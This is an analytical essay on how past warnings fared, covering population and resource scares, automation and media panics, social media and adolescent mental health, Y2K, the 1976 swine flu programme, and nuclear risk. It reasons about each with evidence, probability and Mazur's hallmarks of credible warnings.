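In "The Population Bomb" (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s regardless of any emergency programmes. He also doubted that India would ever feed itself. The fear had some basis. The world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in 35 years, and India had just survived two failed monsoons with the help of American grain.

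Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, in countries including Bangladesh, Cambodia and Ethiopia, and war or government policy caused many of those deaths. But the world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and the average food supply per person has risen from roughly 2,300 to over 2,900 calories a day. In 1966 India imported 18,000 tonnes of seed for new, high-yielding wheat. Its wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The worldwide average number of children per woman also fell, from about five to fewer than two and a half.

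A self-defeating prediction is a warning that fails to come true because people acted on it. Ehrlich's forecast of famine was not one, because India bought the seed two years before his book came out. Fear of famine did motivate the plant breeders, but Ehrlich had said that no programme could prevent the famines, so the success of one is evidence against his forecast.

The alarm about population also did harm. Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to carry out a proposal to sterilise all men with three or more children. In 1976 and 1977, India's government sterilised some eight million people, many of them under pressure. Ehrlich's book didn't cause this, but the campaign shows what governments may do when they believe such forecasts.

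### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon, who compiled the list of disproven scares, thought human ingenuity would make resources cheaper. In 1980 he and Ehrlich bet on the prices of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The basket held $200 worth of each metal, and the loser would pay the change in the basket's value by 1990, adjusted for inflation. All five prices fell in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

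The result depends heavily on the dates, though many people treat it as proof that scarcity is no threat. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) replayed the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. The 1980s were among his 15 worst periods, and his best was the last, 1998 to 2008.

This supports Ehrlich less than it seems to. The 99 periods overlap, so they contain only about ten separate decades of evidence, and they end during a boom in metal prices. The basket also favours whoever bets on a rise. If one metal doubles in price and another halves, $200 of each becomes $400 and $100, a gain of 25 percent. If both prices then return to where they started, a new basket with $200 of each gains another 25 percent. Ehrlich could therefore win repeatedly even if metals never became scarcer.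 According to Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet*, the data scientist Hannah Ritchie extended the comparison to 2022. She found that the winner changed from decade to decade and that prices ended up not very different from those of 1900.

Ehrlich later offered a second bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and carbon dioxide. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, and the two never again agreed on what should count. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* argues that a bet is informative only if both sides agree on that beforehand.

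High prices do little to protect a resource that nobody owns. When cod became scarcer off Newfoundland, each crew still had reason to catch what was left, because other crews would otherwise take it. Inshore fishermen warned in the 1980s that the stock was failing. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. Warnings of scarcity are therefore more credible for resources nobody owns, such as fish in the open sea, than for resources like copper.

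### What "The Limits to Growth" predicted

"The Limits to Growth" (1972) has a reputation for predicting that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. Its authors, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Dennis Meadows, did print numbers that seem to imply this. They calculated how long known reserves would last if use kept growing at a constant rate:

T = ln(1 + rs) / r

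Here s is the number of years the reserves would last at current use, r is the yearly growth in use, and T is the number of years until they run out.

| Resource | Years at current use (s) | Growth in use (r) | Years if use keeps growing (T) | T with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 4.1% | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 3.9% | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 4.6% | 21 | 48 |

The arithmetic is right, but reserves include only what companies have found and can extract at a profit, so they grow with exploration, better technology and higher prices. Miners have since dug up about twice the copper reserves listed in the book, and today's reserves are more than three times the listed amount. Copper use has also grown only about half as fast as the table assumed. The authors added the last column because they expected discoveries, and they didn't present the table as a forecast.

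*The Limits to Growth* (1972) based its main argument on World3, a computer model that linked population, food, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. The modellers ran it under about a dozen sets of assumptions. In the "standard run", with no major change in policy, industrial output per person peaks early in the 21st century and population declines later because resources run short. When the modellers doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. When they assumed that population and industry levelled off early, no collapse occurred. The book did make one conditional prediction, that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, if the trends of 1972 continued. The lack of a collapse so far therefore does not refute it.

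In 2008 Graham Turner, an Australian scientist, reported that 30 years of data matched the standard run well. In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington found a closer match with two other scenarios, one with doubled resources and one with rapid technical progress. Industrial growth stops in both, but only the first ends in a steep collapse. Neither comparison is much evidence about whether a collapse is coming, because the scenarios look alike until about now. Economists also object that World3 has no prices, so it leaves out the response that made Ehrlich's predictions fail in the 1980s. It is still unclear whether the book's warning was right, though Herrington's result suggests that the standard run assumed too few resources.

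### The jobs that computers were going to take

In March 1964 a group of academics and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They argued that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, and they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. American unemployment had reached 7 percent in 1961 and was still above 5 percent when they wrote.

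Machines raise output per worker, but what happens to employment also depends on how much people buy:

growth in employment ≈ growth in output − growth in output per worker

Between 1961 and 1969, American output grew by about 5 percent a year and output per worker by nearly 3 percent, so employment grew by about 2 percent a year. Tax cuts and military spending helped raise demand, and by 1969 unemployment was 3.5 percent. A commission appointed by President Johnson concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". More than twice as many people work in the United States now as in 1964.

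The forecast of mass unemployment was a false alarm, but workers in particular trades were right to worry. Almost all lift operator jobs and most telephone operator jobs disappeared. The economist James Bessen found that of about 270 occupations in the 1950 census, lift operator was the only one that automation had eliminated entirely by 2010. But an occupation can survive while most of its workers lose their jobs. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who work or look for work has also fallen from about 97 to 89 percent since the 1960s, for reasons economists dispute. Demand is not guaranteed to keep up with productivity, and current forecasts about AI and employment are uncertain for the same reason.

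### Confident pessimists and confident optimists

Ehrlich and Simon each applied one big idea to almost every question. The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how well such people forecast. For almost 20 years, he asked experts to put probabilities on three possible outcomes of political and economic events, such as growth falling below, within or above a certain range. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock then checked whether events that someone rated at 10 percent happened about 10 percent of the time, and whether the person gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't.

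The experts barely beat a method that gave each outcome a one-third chance. Their accuracy depended on how they thought, and very little on what they believed. People who combine many smaller ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, did better than hedgehogs, who explain everything with one idea. According to LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, moderates on the scale from optimist to pessimist beat extremists. Extreme optimists overestimated the chance of change for the better, and extreme pessimists overestimated the chance of change for the worse. A passage from Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, included in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner’s Superforecasting*, puts both environmental "doomsters" and "boomsters" in the weaker group.

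Hedgehogs also learned less from mistakes. When a forecast failed, they changed their views by 19 percent of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 59 percent for foxes. If a failure should have cut someone's confidence in a theory from 80 to 50 percent, a typical hedgehog would still be at 74 percent and a fox at 62. One common defence was that only the timing was wrong. Ehrlich wrote in 2009 that "The Population Bomb" had been too optimistic about the future.

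Tetlock also found that simple rules, such as expecting the recent past to continue, beat the experts. Ehrlich applied that rule only to population. He ignored the rise in crop yields, and mass famine would have been a break with the recent past. Tetlock's questions were mostly about ordinary politics and economics, so his results don't show how often warnings of unprecedented disaster come true. The results are still a reason to discount confidence on both sides, especially since LeCompte reports that the forecasters most prominent in the media tended to be the most overconfident.

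### Coffee houses, novels, bicycles and television

People have also warned that everyday novelties would harm health and morals. In December 1675 Charles II of England ordered coffee houses to close because customers spread rumours against his government, but he withdrew the order within days after an outcry. In the 18th century, critics blamed novels for reading addiction and immoral behaviour. In the 1890s, some doctors warned that cycling would strain women's bodies and leave them with a permanently tense "bicycle face". Others feared that it would let young women travel without a chaperone.

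*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a pattern behind such fears. The public worries about a new technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from nothing because they treat the technology as unlike anything before it. By the time they have useful results, people are worrying about the next technology. In 1941, the paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of American children, judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film, and compared those children to alcoholics. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children listened to radio dramas instead of using their phones.

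People worry about nearly every new medium, so worry is a poor sign of danger, though individual worries may still have been correct. The blogger algon33 argues in *The Doomers Were Right* (2025) that many of the predicted changes did occur. By this account, coffee houses helped people organise revolutions, writing made memorised poetry less important, and television destroyed people's ability to read complex works. algon33 argues that later generations no longer see these changes as losses because they value different things, but concedes that many of the predicted dangers never came and that the benefits were mostly worth it.

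The bicycle fits this argument well. "Bicycle face" was nonsense, but bicycles did let women travel more freely, and hardly anyone now regrets it. Coffee houses fit less well. Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café two days before the fall of the Bastille, but American revolutionaries met in taverns, so rebels didn't need coffee houses to organize.

Television did take up children's time, but US reading scores give no sign that it destroyed the ability to read. Orben cites surveys in which American children spent about 10 hours a week on all media in 1934, and 14 hours and 40 minutes on television alone 50 years later. In the US government's long-running reading tests, 17-year-olds scored 285 out of 500 in 1971 and 287 in 2012, after four decades of heavy viewing. The tests began when nearly every home already had a television, so they could have missed an earlier decline,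 and they use short passages rather than whole books.

Reading for fun has declined much more. The share of American 13-year-olds who read for fun almost every day fell from 35 percent in 1984 to 27 percent in 2012 and 14 percent in 2023. Reading scores at that age rose from 255 in 1971 to 263 in 2012, then fell to 256 in 2023, partly because of the pandemic. The timing suggests that phones contributed more than television, and many parents and teachers do care about the decline. In this case, algon33 is right that new media displaced reading, but wrong to say that people lost reading ability in the television era and no longer care.

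### Social media and the young

The current version of this worry has better evidence than most earlier ones. In "The Anxious Generation" (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in anxiety and depression among teenagers after about 2010. The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12 percent in 2011 to 23 percent in 2019.

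Some of the best evidence of harm comes from the early days of Facebook, which opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared the mental health of students at colleges that had Facebook with that of students at colleges still waiting for it. Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. As with lead and IQ, a small average shift can matter at the extreme. If 20 percent of students were above a threshold for depression, this shift would raise the share to about 22.5 percent. But these were college students using a much simpler site on computers, so nobody knows how well the figure applies to a 13-year-old with a phone.

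Sceptics point out that the association is weak among teenagers. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, and some of it may arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. If the effect is as small as either of these studies suggests, it could still harm many people, but it could not explain a near doubling of depression among girls.

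Trends since then don't fit a simple version of Haidt's theory either. Thinkable Review's *The Kids Are All Right Online*, a sceptical article, reports that distress among young Australians has fallen sharply since 2022, although they still use social media heavily. This fall weakens the argument from rising trends, but it can't show that social media is harmless, because something else may have improved. The article also cautions against inferring causes from such graphs.

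Australia has gone furthest in acting on the warning. Since December 2025, it has required ten platforms to keep out children under 16. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents for three months. They compared those just under 16 with those just over, who should be alike in most other ways, and found no clear difference in social media use. More than 85 percent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts.

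However, Barnes and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a drop of 45 percentage points in daily use, so they could easily have missed a modest one. Daily use did fall from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose among older teenagers. The main results show that platforms enforced the ban poorly, but they don't show whether social media does harm, because they measure use rather than mental health.

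Other governments haven't waited for an answer. The UK government's *Growing up online* (2026) sets out a plan to ban social media for under-16s, and Hindustan Times' *Can social media bans protect young people's mental health?* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries are considering bans for minors. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every American state that its platforms had hooked teenagers and harmed their mental health. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's $18 billion settlement to close US lawsuit*. The settlement is poor evidence that social media causes depression, since it shows only what Meta was willing to pay to end a trial.

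British ministers also cited a month-long pilot in which 309 families tried time limits, curfews or removing apps. MLex's *Teens less stressed, focus more in school when off social media* (2026) summarises the ministers' claim that teenagers slept better and felt less stressed. But the families had volunteered and there was no control group, as the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*. Families who want to cut back may feel better only because they expect to.

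A trial that Orben co-leads should provide stronger evidence. In the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, she said she knew of no high-quality study that had substantially cut social media use among healthy under-18s and examined the consequences. The researchers plan to recruit 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, use an app to cap daily social media use for a randomly chosen part of them, and measure anxiety, sleep and bullying after six weeks, according to the Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial*. A clear improvement would support the warning much better than another survey could, but a null result would not rule out harms that take years to build up. The trial runs until May 2027, according to the ISRCTN registry.

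## The Year 2000 bug, swine flu and nuclear war: when the predicted disaster does not come

When a predicted disaster doesn't come, people may have prevented it, they may have been lucky, or it may never have been likely. In all three cases nothing much happens, so to tell them apart one has to look at when people took precautions, what happened to those who took none, whether tests confirmed the mechanism, and how close the disaster came. Scientists could model the atmospheric chemistry to show what the Montreal Protocol prevented, but they can do this in few other cases.

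### The Year 2000 bug

In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), a special committee of the US Senate traced the problem to the high cost of computer memory in the 1950s and 1960s. Programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, and they expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000. Many were still running in the 1990s. In 2000, a program that calculated the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 00 would get −65 instead of 35. Some systems failed early, including a Michigan grocer's tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. The grocer sued the supplier in 1997.

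Nobody knew how bad the failures would be. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, who said in June 1998 that he didn't know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a worldwide recession. He thought the country could have major problems even if every American organisation fixed its own computers.

Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gives an estimate of $100 billion for the United States, though other estimates ran as high as $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. Part of this money bought new equipment that organisations would have needed eventually.

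Hundreds of computers did fail after 1 January 2000. Medicare, the American health programme for the elderly, paid some bills late, credit card companies charged some customers twice, and emergency phone lines had trouble in several places. The Hong Kong Futures Exchange suffered an outage. The committee found no serious disruption anywhere, but it thought the full extent of the failures would never be known, because companies and governments had no reason to publicise them. On an official website, 32 countries reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. One of the worst failures, which came to light only months later, was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and given them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

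### The countries that did little

If the repairs had averted a catastrophe, the places that made the fewest repairs should have suffered most. In 1999 the committee expected the most serious effects to occur abroad and worried particularly about Russia's nuclear power stations and missiles, according to a summary by Internet Scout. Most analysts agreed that Russia, Italy and Spain had spent less per person than the United States, yet none of the three countries had a disaster. The economist John Quiggin later made the same point about small firms, many of which had planned to wait and fix whatever broke.

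The committee gave four reasons why the good results abroad had surprised it. It had been hard to find out how far other countries depended on computers and how well they had prepared. Many countries either set their clocks back or made rapid repairs in the last two months of 1999, using tools and experience from countries that had started early. Multinational companies fixed systems in the countries where they operated. Where repairs came too late, staff stood by to run equipment by hand. Small firms had similar advantages, since they mostly used standard software that its makers had already corrected.

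The less prepared countries and firms were an imperfect control group, because they benefited from other people's repairs. Many people also argued that the United States had more computers, in more complex and interconnected systems, than countries such as Russia. Comparing them with the United States therefore doesn't show that an American bank could safely have left its software alone. But it does show that a country could avoid disaster without spending as much as the United States, and that the committee's forecast for those countries was wrong. The repairs don't excuse that forecast, because the committee knew about them when it made it.

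Another part of the alarm proved wrong before the date arrived. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as pumps and lifts, to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001 percent, at least 2,000 times lower. Luck on the night can't explain the lower rate, because it came from testing the chips.

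The committee judged that the spending had been necessary, but it was hardly neutral, having held 35 hearings to encourage the work. The warning was partly right: programmers had found a real fault that would have disrupted many large organisations if left unfixed, but the fears about chips and unprepared countries were mistaken. It is still unknown how much of the money was wasted.

Some warnings about the Year 2000 bug were self-defeating predictions, which failed because people acted on them. A warning that a system will fail unless someone fixes it isn't wrong if someone fixes it and the system then works. Only unconditional predictions of collapse need to be excused on the grounds that people acted on them, and that excuse holds only to the extent that the repairs prevented a collapse.

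### Swine flu at Fort Dix

In January 1976 respiratory disease broke out at Fort Dix, an army training base in New Jersey. Most of the soldiers tested had that winter's ordinary influenza, the Victoria strain. But one soldier, who had refused to go to hospital and died after going on an overnight hike, had a virus normally found in pigs. It was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 500,000 Americans. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, count 13 identified cases, including the death, and estimate that about 230 recruits caught the virus. None of the 13 was known to have caught it from pigs, so it was spreading between people.

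Three theories made a pandemic seem due:

- Pandemics come every 11 years. They had apparently come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so the next would arrive in about 1979.
- Old flu viruses return after 60 or 70 years, once most people with immunity have died. The virus of 1918 was therefore nearly due.
- A new strain appears at a low level late in one flu season and returns as a major epidemic in the next.

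The virologist Edwin Kilbourne was a prominent advocate of the first theory. He recalls in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that on 13 February, the day The New York Times published his article warning of an imminent pandemic, he learned that the Fort Dix viruses were on their way to his laboratory.

All three theories were based on a handful of pandemics. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, explains that scientists had classified the strain in the 1940s outbreak as new, but it was not truly new. Without that outbreak, the gaps between pandemics since 1890 were 28, 39 and 11 years, so the 11-year cycle rested on a single interval. Dowdle, who had run the laboratory that identified the Fort Dix virus, found solid evidence that only one type of virus had returned naturally, after 79 years.

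### How "possible" became "will"

On 10 March a committee of outside experts advised the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), for which Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed many of those involved, most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody stated a number at the meeting. Few expected anything as deadly as 1918. If the chance of a pandemic was 2 percent, and the chance that a pandemic would be that deadly was also 2 percent, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500.

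The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote in a memorandum that widespread swine flu was "a strong possibility". Two days after Sencer finished it, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus of 1918 would return and that it was projected to kill a million Americans in 1976. No new cases had turned up in the meantime. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population.

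Evidence soon suggested that the threat was smaller than officials had feared. By early April, health officials had found no further spread worldwide, and even at Fort Dix the Victoria strain had outlasted the new one. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. In April and May, a panel of 15 experts put the chance of further outbreaks at 10 percent and thought an epidemic would resemble those of 1957 and 1968, not 1918. Hansen and Tickner report that the programme's scientists knew of the British results. Sencer said officials reconsidered the programme three times, but they didn't stop it until December.

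Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine in about ten weeks. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. By mid-December the CDC had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The rate was between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 among vaccinated people, compared with less than one in a million among unvaccinated people. Officials halted the campaign on 16 December. Later research estimated the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 extra cases.

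The federal government spent over $100 million on the campaign, and the states spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Compensation came to $83 million, and legal and administrative costs probably brought the total cost of the lawsuits to about $100 million.

Vaccination can't explain why the swine flu pandemic never came, because the virus had disappeared from Fort Dix in February, eight months before the first public vaccinations. Luck is harder to rule out, since scientists still didn't know exactly what allows a pandemic strain to emerge, as Dowdle wrote in 2006. Apart from the return of an old strain in 1977, probably through human error, the next flu pandemic came in 2009, when a virus from pigs caused the first one in 41 years.

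### A reasonable decision and a wrong forecast

A decision can be reasonable even if the feared event never happens, as it is reasonable to insure a house that never burns down. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance of a pandemic like that of 1968, which killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. The expected loss was 3,300 lives and $390 million, and a vaccine that prevented half of it would easily have justified the planned budget of about $135 million. At 2 percent, the expected loss falls to 660 lives and $78 million, and the case is much closer. The case for the vaccine therefore depended a good deal on the probability, which Sencer was proud of having refused to put a number on.

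This calculation supports making the vaccine, which officials had to decide on quickly because manufacturers needed fertilised eggs. It doesn't show that officials had to vaccinate people before a second outbreak. At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead, and nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already dismissed storage because the flu could cross the country by air faster than clinics could respond, and immunity took two weeks to develop. But leading sceptics later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months. Neustadt and Fineberg argue in *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, that officials should have treated manufacture and vaccination as separate decisions, perhaps with a second outbreak as the signal to start vaccinating.

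In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the programme they ran, arguing that overreaction is better than underreaction when lives are at stake. Sencer had reason to defend it, since he lost his job over it, but both men also concede that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves serious debate. Preparing in March seems reasonable, but vaccinating healthy people in October, after eight months without another outbreak, is much harder to defend, and officials could have known that at the time.

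### Russell's odds

When a predicted disaster doesn't come, a forecaster who called it certain loses almost all credibility, while one who gave it a 10 percent chance loses little, since no disaster was the likelier outcome. In 1960 the British writer and physicist C. P. Snow said it was a certainty that, if the nuclear arms race continued, some of the bombs would go off within ten years. The race continued and no such explosion followed, so his forecast was wrong.

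The philosopher Bertrand Russell was less absolute. In 1963 he put the odds at three to one against human survival to the end of the century. Human survival therefore had a probability of 1/4 on his view, and about 1 if there was no real danger. The outcome was four times as probable if Russell was wrong, so it should shift the odds against him by a factor of 4:

odds that Russell was right, after 2000 = odds before × (1/4 ÷ 1)

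Someone who had thought the two views equally likely (odds of 1 to 1) should have ended with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 percent chance that Russell was right. Someone who had been 90 percent sure of him (9 to 1) should still have been 69 percent sure (9 to 4). Russell's estimate looks less plausible than it did in 1963, but one outcome can't refute it. The outcome is also only weak evidence against a more moderate pessimist. If the danger had been 20 percent, survival had a probability of 0.8, and the odds shift by a factor of only 1.25.

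The same reasoning applies to a constant risk each year. If the yearly risk is r, the probability of n quiet years is (1 − r)ⁿ. For the 80 or so years since 1945, this gives:

| Risk each year | Chance of 80 quiet years | Chance of disaster in the next 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 95% |

The last row is roughly the yearly risk that Russell's odds imply when spread evenly over 37 years. Eighty years without nuclear war are strong evidence against a risk that high, but they are only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent as if it is 1 percent. That difference in risk matters greatly to anyone planning for the rest of this century. The real risk surely varied from year to year, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may account for a good part of the total.

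It is hard to say how much the warnings themselves helped. After the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, and the United States fitted electronic locks to many of its weapons. But governments didn't disarm as Russell wanted, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak of about 70,000 in 1986.

### Near misses

Near misses are evidence about the danger that a count of quiet years leaves out. Four are especially well known:

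- On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
- On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system.
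- On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had misled the sensors.
- On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike.

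These incidents show that nuclear war was possible, because false warnings reached people with a role in launching nuclear weapons, but they don't show how likely it was. If ten such incidents each had a 5 percent chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 40 percent. At 0.1 percent each, it was about 1 percent. Optimists can point out that other checks remained. In 1979 officers checked radar and satellite data within minutes and saw no missiles, and Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide what to do. Pessimists can answer that such checks might have failed during a crisis, when commanders expected an attack. The list of known incidents is probably incomplete, since governments keep such incidents secret for as long as they can.

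### What survivors can infer

A more basic objection to drawing comfort from survival is that anyone who looks back will find that humanity survived, whether the danger was large or small. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to look back. This is an observer selection effect. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting bias an "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented their own existence.

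On the strictest version of this view, survival is no evidence at all. Any observer in 2000 had to be alive, whether Russell was right or there was no danger, so the factor of 4 shrinks to 1.

The philosopher John Leslie described a case that suggests otherwise, in which a prisoner faces a large firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he would be foolish to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. He has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. In a 2024 paper, the philosopher Teruji Thomas also argued against the claim that the anthropic shadow biases estimates of risk.

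If 50 of 100 possible worlds in 1963 are safe and the other 50 are as dangerous as Russell thought, then by 2000 all the safe worlds still have people in them, but only about 12 or 13 of the dangerous ones do. If you are equally likely to be in any of the surviving worlds, the chance that yours is safe is 80 percent, which is the result of the ordinary update. Those who reject this update say you should take your existence as given before asking what you would observe under each theory. Philosophers still disagree about whether your existence counts as evidence. Taking it as given seems to produce the wrong answer for the prisoner, which is a good reason to prefer the ordinary update.

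Neither approach treats survival as evidence of danger. The disagreement also matters much less for nuclear war than for extinction. Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people, but that would still leave about three billion to record it. People could easily have survived to observe a nuclear war since 1945, so the absence of one counts as evidence in nearly the ordinary way.

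## Early signs that separated true warnings from false alarms

People have to judge a new warning before the outcome is clear. *Health Scares*, a research review, distinguishes a scare by the gap between perceived and actual risk. This is a fair definition, but it doesn't help at the outset, when nobody knows the actual risk. Allan Mazur instead looked for hallmarks, features visible when a warning first appears that are associated with its later proving true or false.

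### Mazur's hallmarks

Mazur examined 31 health warnings, 18 true and 13 false. For each, he considered where the alarm originated, its main sponsors' biases and the kind of press coverage it received. The cases included X-rays, the storage of radioactive waste and thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004).

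The clearest sign was the source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared in isolation than if the news was already full of other health threats. *Resources* quotes Mazur's finding that "hyped" warnings, which sources or journalists had pushed unusually hard, were no more or less likely to be valid than the rest.

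The radium dial painters are an older and especially clear example of the first hallmark. From 1917 to 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch and clock dials with luminous paint containing radium, and shaped their brushes with their tongues. By 1931, eighteen of them had died. Harrison Martland, who published studies of the dial painters from 1925 onwards, concluded that ten micrograms of radium spread through the skeleton could kill someone years later. He was right, but few people applied the lesson elsewhere. In *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, Mazur (1996) recalls that doctors shrank his tonsils with X-rays in 1944, a treatment that was later found to cause thyroid cancer.

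Eminent scientists can be unreliable once they join a political fight, so the word "ordinary" matters here. In the 1950s scientists disagreed about fallout from nuclear tests. According to Mazur, supporters of testing such as the physicist Edward Teller played down the risks, while opponents exaggerated them. Linus Pauling, who later signed the memorandum on automation, claimed that each test releasing 10 megatons' worth of fission products might kill 100,000 people.

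The fallout protest may also help explain why isolated warnings did better. It came from the left and the protest against fluoridated drinking water came from the right, but they made nearly the same claims. Both objected to forced exposure to traces of something poisonous at higher doses, and both worried that it would cause cancer and build up along the food chain. Once the public fears one trace poison, a claim about another probably needs less evidence to make the news.

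Dismissing a claim because of who else believes it is a mistake. American health officials began a ten-year trial of fluoridation in 1945, but gave in to pressure to promote it before the trial was over. Mazur calls that reckless because the safety data were so crude, although better evidence later supported the officials. Some opponents were respectable scientists and doctors with sensible doubts, but commentators ignored them because the movement was known for its cranks.

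### How far to trust the hallmarks

Rachel Carson's "Silent Spring" was right about the birds, though it had neither of the two favourable hallmarks. Carson wrote as a journalist and a citizen, not as a researcher at an institution, and according to Resources, her readers still remembered the false alarm over cranberries and the true one over thalidomide. There are more exceptions outside Mazur's sample. Lucy Deane, who reported the danger of asbestos in 1898, was a government official. The false alarms about the death of Germany's forests and a link between the MMR vaccine and autism came from professors and doctors with respectable posts.

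Exceptions don't refute a hallmark that only changes how likely a warning is to be true, but the small sample is a more serious problem. If about half of the 31 warnings came from ordinary research, changing the verdict on one of them would move the share of true warnings in that half by six or seven percentage points. Mazur also examined several features, so one could have seemed to work by chance, as with the many comparisons in the phone studies.

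Hindsight could have influenced the coding too. The book's contents list, as printed by the bookseller NHBS, has a chapter that judges whether the warnings were true, followed by one that codes their features. A coder has to decide whether a campaigner with a science degree counts as a scientist or a citizen, and it is easier to remember the person as a scientist if the warning came true. Using coders who don't know the verdicts would address this, but it would be hard to find suitable people who don't know how the thalidomide case turned out.

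Mazur's result about press coverage is narrower than people usually take it to be, because all 31 warnings in the sample were public controversies that had received a good deal of attention. The result suggests that extra publicity doesn't indicate whether an already famous warning is true. It can't show whether famous warnings are true more often than obscure ones.

### Few parallels among the false positives

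Hansen and Tickner looked for common features in their four regulatory false positives and found few. Officials expected swine flu because a small outbreak fitted three theories about influenza. They acted on saccharin because of evidence from a single animal species, and on maize blight because they couldn't foresee the weather. Hansen and Tickner conclude from the lack of a pattern that regulators need a flexible approach.

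The four false positives alone couldn't have shown how to recognize a false alarm. Even if all four had rested on animal tests, that would be a sign of a false alarm only if true warnings rested on such tests less often. The same list contained 28 real risks, but the chapter doesn't compare the two groups on features that people could have seen at the start.

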